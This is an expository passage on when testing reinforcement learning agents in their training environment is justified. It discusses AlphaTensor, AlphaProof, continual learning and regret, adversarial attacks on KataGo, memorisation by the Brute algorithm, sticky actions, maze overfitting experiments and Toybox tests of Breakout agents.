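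The rare event may have been possible in the training environment all along, with too few test episodes to show it. If an event happens once in every 10,000 episodes on average, an evaluation of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing it. A same-environment test can therefore meet every condition and still be too short to reveal rare events.

### Fixed systems and fixed rules

Testing in the training environment is most clearly justified when the game has been solved. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program from 2007, which plays perfectly, so further learning could not improve its results. Perfect play is safe against any opponent, so it doesn't matter who the opponent will be. However, the program's perfect play came from exhaustive search, and reinforcement learning agents rarely come with such a guarantee.

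More typical examples are policies that researchers trained in advance and then froze. Behdin and colleagues list well-known ones, including agents that control high-altitude balloons, the magnets of a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma for fusion research) and cars in the video game Gran Turismo. They think freezing the policies worked because the environments were stable or easy to simulate accurately, or because the deployment was too brief or localised for much drift. A controller that meets the conditions in a short experiment could therefore fail them in a permanent installation.

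The list also includes AlphaGo, which learned Go partly by playing itself and then beat the champion Lee Sedol. The rules were the same as in training, but AlphaGo had not trained against Lee, so the match was not purely a test in the training environment.

### Searches for something checkable

In some projects the policy is only a tool for finding something else, and nobody will use it afterwards. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, AlphaTensor, which searches for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The obvious method for two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven.

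A three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, can represent the whole task of multiplying matrices of a given size. If the tensor T is a sum of R especially simple tensors, each built from three lists of numbers u, v and w, then there is a method that needs only R multiplications. Fawzi and colleagues made finding such a sum into a single-player game. The game starts with S₀ = T, and on each move the agent chooses u, v and w and subtracts the simple tensor they define:

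S_t = S_(t−1) − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The agent wins when nothing is left of T. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the return of a winning game is minus the number of multiplications. The moves in a winning game add up to T, so the method is correct for all matrices of that size.

AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices that takes 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0), compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix from 80 to 76. A held-out test would add nothing to our confidence in these methods, because they would be correct even if the network had found them by accident. Fawzi and colleagues also say that the agent transfers what it learns between matrix sizes, but the correctness of a method is not evidence for this claim about the agent.

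AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, illustrates both kinds of claim. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained it on about 80 million formal statements. When it fails to prove a hard new statement, another program writes many variants, such as simpler or more general ones. AlphaProof then trains on these variants, which sometimes enables it to prove the original. On two sets of competition problems, the share it solved was 15 percentage points higher with this extra training than with a long search alone, but the training took hundreds of chip-days per problem.

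AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid whether or not the specially trained network could prove anything else. To support their claims about AlphaProof's general ability, however, Hubert and colleagues used held-out problems, including those from even-numbered years of the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question, so people wrote the formal versions of the test problems by hand.

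Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, treat a single problem as the entire environment. Their method, TTT-Discover, continues to train a language model on its own attempts at that problem. They point out that there is no deployment phase, so the policy can be terrible on average as long as it produces one record-breaking solution. This makes J_M(π) the wrong thing to maximise. They instead use

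log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward for an attempt and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. For example, suppose policy A always earns 0.8, while policy B earns 0.2 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the rest of the time. A has much the better average, 0.8 against 0.28. But with β = 20 the formula gives A 16 and B about 17.7, so training would favour B, which is the right choice if only the best of many attempts counts.

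A typical TTT-Discover run makes 25,600 attempts and costs around $500. TTT-Discover improved the upper bound in one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, lowering it from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote a program for a graphics chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition.

Some of these products are easier to check than others. Anyone can recompute the bound. The program's speed depends on the chip, and TTT-Discover's lead over the best human entry was much smaller on a different model of chip (1,161 microseconds against 1,371). TTT-Discover also produced a method for removing noise from measurements of single cells. Biologists would want to use the method on new measurements, so it needs a test on data that wasn't used in the search, even though the language model does not.

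*ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system, which used a small open model to improve the best known bounds on two open problems, one of them about packing circles. Training on one problem also made the model better at others. This is a finding about generalisation, so it required testing the model on those other problems. *CURIO* (2026) added an exploration signal based on prediction errors to this kind of training, again to find the best single candidate.

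### Agents that learn in use

In the traditional view of reinforcement learning, an agent searches for the best policy and stops learning once it finds it. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with continual reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps adapting indefinitely. Such an agent never has a finished policy to test elsewhere, so the natural score is the reward it earns as it learns, even while it is making early mistakes.

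Patterson and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to get through a maze. By the end of its run, it was earning a return of about 0.84 to 0.86 per episode, but its average over the whole learning curve was 0.827 because that includes the lower returns it earned while still learning.

Another way to express this cost is regret, the reward an agent loses by not having used the best policy from the beginning. Over K episodes it is

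Regret(K) = Σ [J_M(π*) − J_M(π_k)], summed over k = 1, …, K

where π* is the best policy in M and π_k is the policy the agent uses in episode k. On the grid, π* scores 1. An agent that fails its first 20 episodes and then always succeeds has a regret of 20 after 100 episodes, while one that needs 60 episodes to learn has a regret of 60. An evaluation run at the end would give both of them 100%.

Computing regret requires J_M(π*), which is usually unknown outside small problems. If every agent has the same environment and number of episodes, ranking them by total expected reward gives the same order without requiring J_M(π*). Counting in episodes can also be misleading. Patterson and colleagues imagine an agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and plays almost perfectly in its second. It seems to learn very fast when learning is measured in episodes, but not when it is measured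 in steps.

Lyft was right to test its system for matching drivers with passengers in the cities where it would operate, since it wanted to know how the system would perform there. According to Behdin and colleagues, in 2021 it became the first documented ride-sharing system to keep updating its matching policy by reinforcement learning after deployment. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible later. Before the global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems in the same market. The new system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue.

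In research, though, the reward earned while learning can be badly misleading because of how people choose hyperparameters. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, object that designers usually try each setting over the agent's whole lifetime, then report a lifetime with the best one. In *Position* (2025), a later version of the paper, they give the example of Atari, where designers test each setting for 200 million frames before reporting results on 200 million frames. An agent that had to learn in use would get only one lifetime. If a designer tries 50 settings and reports the best, with a regret of 20, the total regret of the search is at least 50 × 20 = 1,000.

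Mesbahi and colleagues propose restricting tuning to the first k% of the agent's lifetime. If an experiment lasts n steps, the designer tries each setting for 0.01 × k × n steps, picks the best one, and then runs the agent for all n steps without further adjustment.

They tried this with DQN on two tasks, allowing 100,000 steps of tuning for a lifetime of 10 million (k = 1). In one task, the agent caught falling objects with a paddle, and two of the numbers it observed were swapped every 10,000 steps. In the other, it balanced a pole on a cart. Performance collapsed after the tuning period in both tasks, whichever of three criteria they used to choose the settings.

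The pole-balancing task's dynamics don't change, so drift can't explain the collapse there. A likelier explanation is that settings that help an agent learn quickly at the start work badly in the long run. In the paddle task, tuning over a short period led to a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole lifetime led to 0.0001.

One per cent is a harsh limit, and performance improved as k was raised. Even so, the results show how much lifetime tuning can contribute to a score. Mesbahi and colleagues also found that several techniques for preserving a network's ability to learn did surprisingly well under restricted tuning, so the restriction can help identify methods that would suit real use.

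The objection is weaker if the aim is only to solve a simulated environment. Patterson and colleagues make an exception for that case because a designer can restart the simulator as often as necessary. They add that the tuning should count as part of the algorithm and toward the total computation it uses.

### Why learn if the environment is known?

Whiteson and colleagues point out that if the target contains only one environment and its rules are known, the designer could use a planning method instead of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses experience to reduce uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, and there is no such uncertainty in this case. One planning method, dynamic programming, works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Planning is still possible when the environment includes chance events, because once their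 probabilities are known, more data won't help to predict them.

When the rules of an environment are known, planning can in principle find the best policy, and on a grid with 25 cells it would be the sensible choice. In larger environments, the exact calculation is too big to do. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for any computer to list, and most interesting versions of AlphaTensor's game have more than 10¹² possible actions at every step. In such cases learning approximates the calculation, often together with planning. For example, AlphaTensor's network guides a search through possible moves.

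The objection does limit what a high score shows. In a fully known environment, a high score shows that the method is a good way to compute a policy, and the methods it should be compared with include planning programs. The score is much weaker evidence that the method would learn well in an environment whose rules were unknown.

### A simulator is not the machine

If an agent learns in a simulator and then controls a physical robot, D contains the robot's environment and not the simulator. In the formula above, ε is then 1, and the bounds on the true score are 0 and 1. The training score can't be used to predict performance on the robot without separate evidence that the two environments are alike.

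Behdin and colleagues report that policies trained only in simulation often fail on physical robots. Friction and mass are hard to model precisely, parts wear out, sensors respond with different delays, and camera images don't look like rendered ones. Engineers often vary the simulator's settings during training or adjust them to match measurements of the real system. Behdin and colleagues object that these methods assume engineers can close the gap between simulator and robot before deployment, and would prefer agents to keep learning on the robot.

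Whether or not they are right, the final test has to take place on the physical system. Gran Turismo is also a simulator, but the racing agent's job is to drive in the game, so the game is the target environment.

### The opponent can change

Many strong game programs learn by playing against copies of themselves (self-play). The opponent's replies determine which state the learner sees next, so changing the opponent formally changes the transition function T, even though the rules and the board stay the same.

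Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how much this can matter. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training adversaries against a frozen copy of it. Each adversary learned only from its own moves and could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, they trained an adversary that won more than 97% of games against it at settings where KataGo was superhuman. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. More search helped only partly, as KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move.

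The adversary isn't good at Go. Human amateurs can beat it, and its policy does badly against opponents other than the one it was trained to beat. Testing it against that same opponent is still justified, because its purpose was to find a weakness in KataGo, and anyone can replay the games and see the weakness. KataGo itself is an example of the danger of same-environment testing. Human experts have also learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

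KataGo's results against ordinary opponents were accurate. They would be a reasonable guide for someone who wanted a practice partner. But if opponents are free to look for weaknesses, the average over a fixed D is no longer the right measure, because the opponent in effect chooses the environment. The relevant score is then closer to the worst case:

min J_M(π), over all the opponents M that someone could realistically produce

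Later defences ran into the same difficulty. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then never won, but after some further training it won 92% of games.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The last defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers. A newly trained one, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games, though it did worse when the defender searched more.
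- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. This also lost to ring attacks.

In each round of the second defence, the defender learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, so a test against that attacker would have made the problem look solved. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, and a human would find them no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program gains little from exploring unusual positions when its opponent has the same strength and habits.

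Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes transformer layers with the usual kind. It reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%, but the results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that a new adversary trained against the improved network might do much better.

### Training somewhere else

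Even when the target is a single environment, training there does not always produce the best score. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, compare this to tennis, where a beginner may learn more on a calm indoor court than outside in the wind. They built 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, many with random noise added to the transition probabilities, so that the game sometimes jumped to a normally impossible state. They then tested agents in a noisy game, comparing those trained in that game with those trained in the noise-free version.

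In several cases, the agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game. The same happened with some more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that could teleport. In one PacMan layout, however, the agents trained without noise did worse.

Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the agents had explored. When agents trained without noise and agents trained in the target environment had tried mostly the same actions in the same states, the noise-free training worked as well or better. When their exploration differed a lot, training in the target environment tended to work better. The relationship was fairly weak, with correlations of 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong.

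By definition, no policy can outperform the optimal policy for the noisy game when tested in that game. So where agents trained elsewhere did better, the agents trained in the noisy game must have learned a suboptimal policy. The effect therefore depends on how well a particular learning method does with limited training (1,000 episodes in these experiments). The main results also come from simple methods that store a separate value for every state and action, and Bono and colleagues are unsure how far the conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning.

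None of this is a reason against testing in the target environment, which is how Bono and colleagues found out which agents were better. But it does mean that a developer with a single target should consider training agents in other environments too, and compare all the resulting policies in the target environment.

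## High scores from memorisation

An agent can earn a high score in its training environment by memorising what to do there. The agent on the first section's grid did this with a list of eight moves. This also works in far more complicated games, as long as they always respond to the same actions in the same way.

### Playing without looking

An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent carries out without looking at the state. A closed-loop policy chooses each action after seeing where the last one led. In a deterministic game with a single starting state, looking doesn't improve the best possible score. Anyone could write down the actions that the best closed-loop policy takes in one episode and play them back, and the game would go through the same states and pay the same rewards. So

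max G(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = max J_M(π)

where the maximum on the left is over all sequences of actions and the one on the right is over all policies.

When a game involves chance, the best fixed plan may score lower than an agent that responds to what happens. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent moves twice, each time up or down. Going down first gives a reward of 20 whatever the second move is. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, up gives 30 and down gives nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A fixed plan that starts with up averages 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so the best fixed plan is to go down first and get 20. An agent that observes the state before its second move can go up first and get 30 every time.

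Finding a good sequence of actions can also be much easier than learning a policy. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which develops algorithms for learning open-loop sequences, explains that a sequence needs only one action for each time step, while a policy needs one for each state.

Atari games are deterministic partly by accident. Hausknecht and Stone write in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers commonly generated "random" numbers with a calculation whose starting value they had to write into the cartridge. They drew a new number on every frame, including the frames of the title screen, so the game turned out differently depending on how long a human player took to start. A program that starts every game on the same frame removes this variation. The Arcade Learning Environment also contains code to guarantee that every game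 starts in exactly the same configuration.

### How Brute works

Machado and colleagues show how far memorisation could go by describing Brute, an algorithm some of them had developed earlier. Brute stores all its experience in a tree. Each node is the full history of actions and observations since the start of the game, and each branch is an action the agent has tried from there. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once after a given history shows what it will always do there.

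Each episode goes as follows:

1. Brute starts at the root of the tree and takes the action with the highest estimated value at each node. With a small probability, it takes a random action instead. This probability falls as a node gets more visits, so Brute experiments less with openings it has already played many times.
2. If a random action leads out of the known tree, Brute has no estimates to go on. It plays at random until the game ends and adds the new histories to the tree.
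3. Brute then works backwards from the end of the game to the root and updates the value of each action it took:

q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b), over all actions b

Here h is the history, r is the reward for taking action a, and h′ is the history that results. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so q(h, a) is the best total reward that Brute has achieved from that point on. The true best value is at least as high.

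Suppose Brute scores 300 in its first game. In the second game it repeats the same moves until a random action at move 40 starts a new branch, and it scores 340. The update raises the value of the new branch, so Brute follows it in the third game. If the second game had ended with 250, the old branch would have kept the higher value and Brute would have gone back to it. Its best known score therefore never falls.

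The histories include what was on the screen, but in a deterministic game the actions already determine the screen, so the tree is in effect a store of action sequences. Machado and colleagues think it works because individual actions matter little in most Atari games, so an agent can do well by concentrating on a few promising paths.

They report that Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games in a 2015 evaluation by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*. That is a remarkable result for a program that cannot respond to anything new, although it may reflect how weak many learning programs were. In the same year, Talvitie and Bowling compared five simple learning agents in *Pairwise Relative Offset Features for Atari 2600 Games*, and the best of them averaged 6 points in Breakout. An early version of DQN had scored 168, under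 a different protocol.

Machado and colleagues ran Brute themselves on five games and compared it with two learning programs. Brute beat both in only two games, Asterix and Space Invaders. In Freeway it scored about 1 point, while the learning programs scored 32. Memorisation therefore did not reliably produce high scores, but a high score in a deterministic game was still not evidence that an agent could react to what it saw.

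### Random starts and sticky actions

The random idle moves mentioned in the first section defeat a single memorised sequence, since the game is in a different state by the time the agent takes over. However, the game is still deterministic afterwards, so if there can be up to 30 idle moves, there are at most 31 different starts, and an agent could memorise a sequence for each. In Freeway, the idle moves have no effect.

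*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) tested agents from 100 starting points per game taken from a human expert's play, known as human starts, out of concern that agents could "learn to remember sequences of actions". Double DQN, the paper's improved version of DQN, still did well, which was some evidence that it had not simply memorised its games.

Human starts test an agent in a wider range of situations, but Machado and colleagues note that the rest of the game is also deterministic with this method, and that methods like Brute still perform well. Choosing meaningful and unbiased starting points is also hard. For example, a player can score 21 points in Pong from the beginning, but not from a point late in the game.

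Random actions would add chance throughout the episode, but they can do too much damage. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid, and one wrong move can mean jumping off the edge and losing a life. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the one the agent has just chosen:

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς

A_t = A_(t−1) with probability ς

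Here a_t is the action the agent chooses, A_t is the one the environment carries out, and ς is the stickiness, usually 0.25. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the Arcade Learning Environment documentation, explains that 0.25 was the highest value at which human testers couldn't notice any lag.

If the agent switches to a new action and keeps choosing it, the action is delayed by exactly k frames with probability ς^k × (1 − ς). With ς = 0.25, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is only a third of a frame. An agent that watches the screen can usually cope with these delays, and it can choose a different action during one. In Q*bert, for example, it can stop pressing a direction before its character lands near the edge.

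If a memorised sequence changes action 100 times, and each change has a 0.75 chance of happening on time, the probability that they all do is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Brute can't easily adapt to these delays. Machado and colleagues modified its tree to estimate probabilities and trained it with sticky actions, but delays keep producing histories that Brute has never seen, so most of what it has stored is useless.

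The table gives the average scores of Brute and DQN over the last 100 episodes of 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

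With sticky actions, Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, the two games it had been winning. DQN's scores hardly changed. The other learning program, which used Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features, lost nearly a fifth of its score in those two games and less in the others. Sticky actions therefore make some games a little harder for learning programs, but Brute's losses were much larger.

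Hausknecht and Stone had already found a similar pattern with neural networks produced by simulated evolution. Networks evolved in deterministic games did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness. Those evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust.

### Current practice

Sticky actions with ς = 0.25 are now the recommended setting for Atari games, and the Arcade Learning Environment has them on by default. But many researchers use its games through a Python interface that offers two versions of each game, one with the recommended stickiness and one with none. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page calls the version without stickiness "the most popular". EnvPool, a fast simulator, also sets stickiness to zero by default, according to its *Atari* documentation.

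Recent papers are also divided on sticky actions. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses a stickiness of 0.25 in both training and testing, on 57 games, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) also uses sticky actions. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take images and text as input, combines a stickiness of 0.25 with 1 to 30 idle moves at the start of Pong. *AtariBench* (2026) tests the same kind of model on 20 games but turns sticky actions off to remove randomness. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) uses a stickiness of 0.25 in some runs and none in others.

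Readers have to check the experimental settings before comparing scores. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for this kind of research, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and Rainbow, though Rainbow still outscored DQN. Even papers that use sticky actions may make the task easier in different ways. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that most research with sticky actions still gives the agent only the buttons that work in that game, which is game-specific knowledge.

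### The maze experiments

Brute works very differently from a neural network, so it was unclear whether the same remedies would catch a network that had memorised its training environment. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) investigated this with a maze game in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They are not the same team as Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, who ran the Thrower experiment in the first section.

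Most of the numbers below come from the simplest version of the game, a room of 9 by 9 cells with no obstacles. It contains five objects. Two add 1 point each, two subtract 1 point each, and the fifth is a key that adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 0.01 points for walking into a wall and 1 point for failing to reach the key within 200 steps. The maximum reward is therefore 2.1, while an untrained agent that moves at random would be expected to score below zero. The agent sees the whole map, including its own position and the type of each object. Two harder versions use a 13 by 13 map, one with eight scattered obstacles and one with walls that form tunnels.

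A random seed fixes the layout of each level. Zhang and colleagues set aside some seeds for testing and trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 others. They used A3C, a method in which several copies of the agent play at the same time and update one shared network. Another copy played only the test levels and did not update the network, so they could compare training and test scores throughout training. Most of the agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

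They then repeated the experiment, but in each training level they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p, so a diamond might be worth 1 point in one level and -1 in another. The seed also determined these flips, so a level had the same rewards every time the agent played it. They left the test levels unchanged and rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1. With p = 0.5, an object's type does not predict whether its reward is positive or negative, so the agent can do well in training only by memorising each level, and what it memorises cannot help it choose objects in a new one.

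These are the results for convolutional agents in the empty room, averaged over the three agents with the best training scores:

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, test | Random signs (p = 0.5), training | Random signs (p = 0.5), test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

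With normal rewards, all four groups of agents have a perfect training score. On new levels, agents trained on 10 levels do about as badly as an agent that has learned nothing, while those trained on 10,000 still score perfectly, so the generalisation gap falls from 2.2 to zero.

With random signs there was no pattern to learn, yet the networks memorised up to 1,000 levels almost perfectly. With 10,000 levels they began to run out of capacity, but still scored 1.2 in training. They evidently overfitted despite two features of reinforcement learning that might have prevented it. Its networks tend to be small, and an agent passes through a huge number of different states even when it trains on only a few levels.

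When p = 0.2, one sign in five is flipped on average. Agents trained on 1,000 of these levels scored 2.0 in training and 1.1 on the test levels. With 10,000 levels, the training score fell to 1.6 but the test score rose to 1.5. The second group probably couldn't memorise all the exceptions and had to rely more on each object's usual value. Choosing agents by their training score would have favoured the ones that did worse on new levels.

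The type of network also affected test scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have no built-in assumption that an object means the same thing wherever it appears. With normal rewards, both types scored 2.1 in training at every set size. On the test levels, the fully connected networks scored −0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9, lower than the convolutional networks in every case. A larger convolutional network was better at memorising random signs, scoring 1.6 instead of 1.2 in training on 10,000 levels, but it still scored 2.1 on the normal test levels after training on 10,000 levels. Generalisation therefore depended on how well the network's built-in assumptions suited the task and how many levels it had seen, and the capacity to memorise did not by itself prevent it.

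### Why the remedies miss a memorising network

Zhang and colleagues then took agents trained without added randomness and retested them on their training levels with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. The overfitted agents kept their high scores, including those trained on 10 levels and those trained on random signs, which did badly on the test levels.

Varying the stickiness from 0 to 1 didn't reveal which agents had memorised their levels. Agents trained on 10 levels and agents trained on 10,000 had almost identical curves, despite the large difference between them on new levels. Zhang and colleagues mainly used a version of sticky actions that repeats the last action the agent chose, even if the environment never carried it out. With a stickiness of 0.99, this version delays nearly every action by one step, and an agent trained on only 10 levels could still collect all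 the available reward. When they instead repeated the last action the environment had carried out, as in the formula above, a stickiness of 0.99 left every agent standing still, including those that did well on new levels.

The reason is that these networks memorise responses to the current observation, whereas Brute memorises actions tied to an exact history, which a single delay makes useless. A network has in effect learned "in this maze, from around here, go right". If a sticky action moves the agent one cell up instead, the new observation is nearly identical and the network still produces a suitable response. The agent has probably also been in that cell before, because its policy chooses actions partly at random and so often left the best route during training. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "soft" lookup table.

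They illustrate it with an agent trained on 10 tunnel mazes. In one of its training mazes, sticky actions pushed it off course, but it moved back and still collected both good objects. In an unfamiliar maze, it stayed near its starting corner for all 200 steps, often walking into walls. In the same training maze, a sticky action pushed an agent trained on 10,000 levels into an object that carried a one-point penalty, so the better agent got the lower score in that episode. Such bad luck should even out over many episodes, but it shows that sticky actions can add noise without much information.

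Random starts were sometimes more revealing. When Zhang and colleagues moved the agent trained on 10 mazes to a distant part of the same maze, it got stuck in a corner until time ran out. It had memorised only the area around its usual routes. In the empty room, however, overfitted agents still scored highly from random starts, perhaps because every cell in a small, open room is close to one the agent has visited.

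Another agent passed both tests. It had trained on 1,000 mazes with random signs, which was enough for it to learn to navigate from any position. It had also memorised which objects to collect in each maze, so from a new starting position it walked to the objects it remembered as good. Random starts test whether an agent can navigate, so they couldn't show that this agent's knowledge of the rewards applied only to mazes it had seen.

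Zhang and colleagues chose these examples by hand and treated them as supplementary to the averages. They concluded that random starts were the better test in their mazes. Machado and colleagues had preferred sticky actions, mainly because it is difficult to put an Atari game into a random valid state. Each team chose the most practical test for its own environment, and the two findings are compatible. Sticky actions were designed to expose an agent that depends on exact timing, and they do so reliably. They don't test whether an agent can play a level it hasn't seen, because the agent still plays the training levels.

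Adding randomness to training did not reliably prevent overfitting in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Random starts and sticky actions each raised test scores a little, but agents could still fit random signs almost perfectly in the empty room. In the version with obstacles, combining the two made it harder to memorise large numbers of levels, but serious overfitting remained. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separate training and test levels even for environments that already involve chance.

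The experiments used small mazes and one family of learning methods, so they don't show how often sticky actions fail to reveal overfitting elsewhere. But one clear failure is enough to show that a good score under sticky actions doesn't prove that an agent generalises.

### When memorised routines are useful

Zhang and colleagues don't regard all memorisation as a fault. People rely on muscle memory to act quickly without thinking, even though these routines often fail when something small changes. Their example is a bicycle with reversed steering, which can take an experienced cyclist months to learn to ride. They suggest that what matters is noticing when a routine has stopped working and switching to something more flexible, and that studying overfitting could help researchers build agents that do this.

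Memorised sequences can also be a stage in training. Uber's Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of interesting situations in a game and the best route found so far to each. It repeatedly returns to one of these situations, explores from there, and replaces a route whenever it finds a better one. Like Brute, it can exploit a deterministic game to find high-scoring sequences. A second phase, called robustification, trains a policy that can cope with disturbances. This approach is sensible as long as any claim about the final policy is based on a test of that policy.

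Some tasks are regular enough that an open-loop policy solves them well. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) made simulated robots walk by driving each joint with a rhythmic signal. The signals ignored the robot's state, although a separate controller turned them into forces on the joints. The policy had only tens of adjustable numbers, compared with many thousands in a typical neural network. Without any random variation in training, it worked on a real robot, while the deep reinforcement learning algorithms it was compared with failed. It also tolerated very noisy sensors, as expected, since the policy doesn't use them.

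## Whether a high score shows that the agent understands the game

People often describe a high-scoring agent as though it understood its game. After DQN's results appeared in *Nature* in 2015, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) credited it with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Their example came from Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. The *Nature* paper also said that agents must form efficient representations of what they observe and "use these to generalize past experience to new situations". *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a claim about DQN's abilities, although the sentence describes the task that agents face.

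DQN's scores were evidence that its learning algorithm could learn many different games. With the same network design and settings each time, it beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of 49 games and scored above 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half of the 49. But each network played only the game it had learned, so the scores don't show whether a network trained on Breakout could play a slightly different version of it.

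We also can't tell from them why the ball went through the wall. One agent might look for a gap in the bricks and aim at it, while another always sends the ball to the right-hand column and soon makes a hole there. Like the two agents on the grid in the first section, they could earn the same score. To tell them apart, we need a board on which they would act differently, such as one with a gap on the left.

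### Tests with an edited game

Foley and colleagues built Toybox to make such experiments possible. The Arcade Learning Environment runs the original game programs, which keep their state in 1,024 bits of unlabelled memory, so a researcher can't easily remove a brick or reverse the ball. Toybox is a set of rewritten games that look and play almost like the originals. A researcher can pause one at any point, edit the state and let the agent continue from there.

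The tests are modelled on acceptance testing in software engineering. The researcher first writes down a behaviour that an agent should show if it has learned a certain concept. The researcher then edits the game to create situations that call for this behaviour, runs the agent in each one, and accepts or rejects it based on the results. Each edited board changes the starting distribution p, so these are held-out environments by the definitions in the first section, even though the rules stay the same.

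Editing a game's state to test an agent only works if the researcher knows how the game operates. In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, a researcher might place enemies next to an agent to test whether it avoids them. But the original game's enemies seem to follow fixed loops stored in a table, so an enemy that has been moved jumps to the next position in its table, and the edit achieves nothing. In a second Toybox paper, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) therefore wrote new enemies that choose each move based on their current position, including some that chase the player on sight. Witty and colleagues had also used a rewritten Amidar, and found that a minor change to the state could dramatically reduce a trained agent's reward.

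### Three requirements in Breakout

In the 2018 paper, Foley and colleagues tested two Breakout agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. One had trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points in normal play, while the other had trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777. A complete game has two levels worth 432 points each, so the second agent was not far from the maximum of 864.

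One study set three requirements for an agent that has learned Breakout. It should catch the ball whatever angle it starts from, quickly clear any single brick left on the board, and quickly open and use a tunnel wherever one is nearly complete. Each agent had 30 trials in every condition, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

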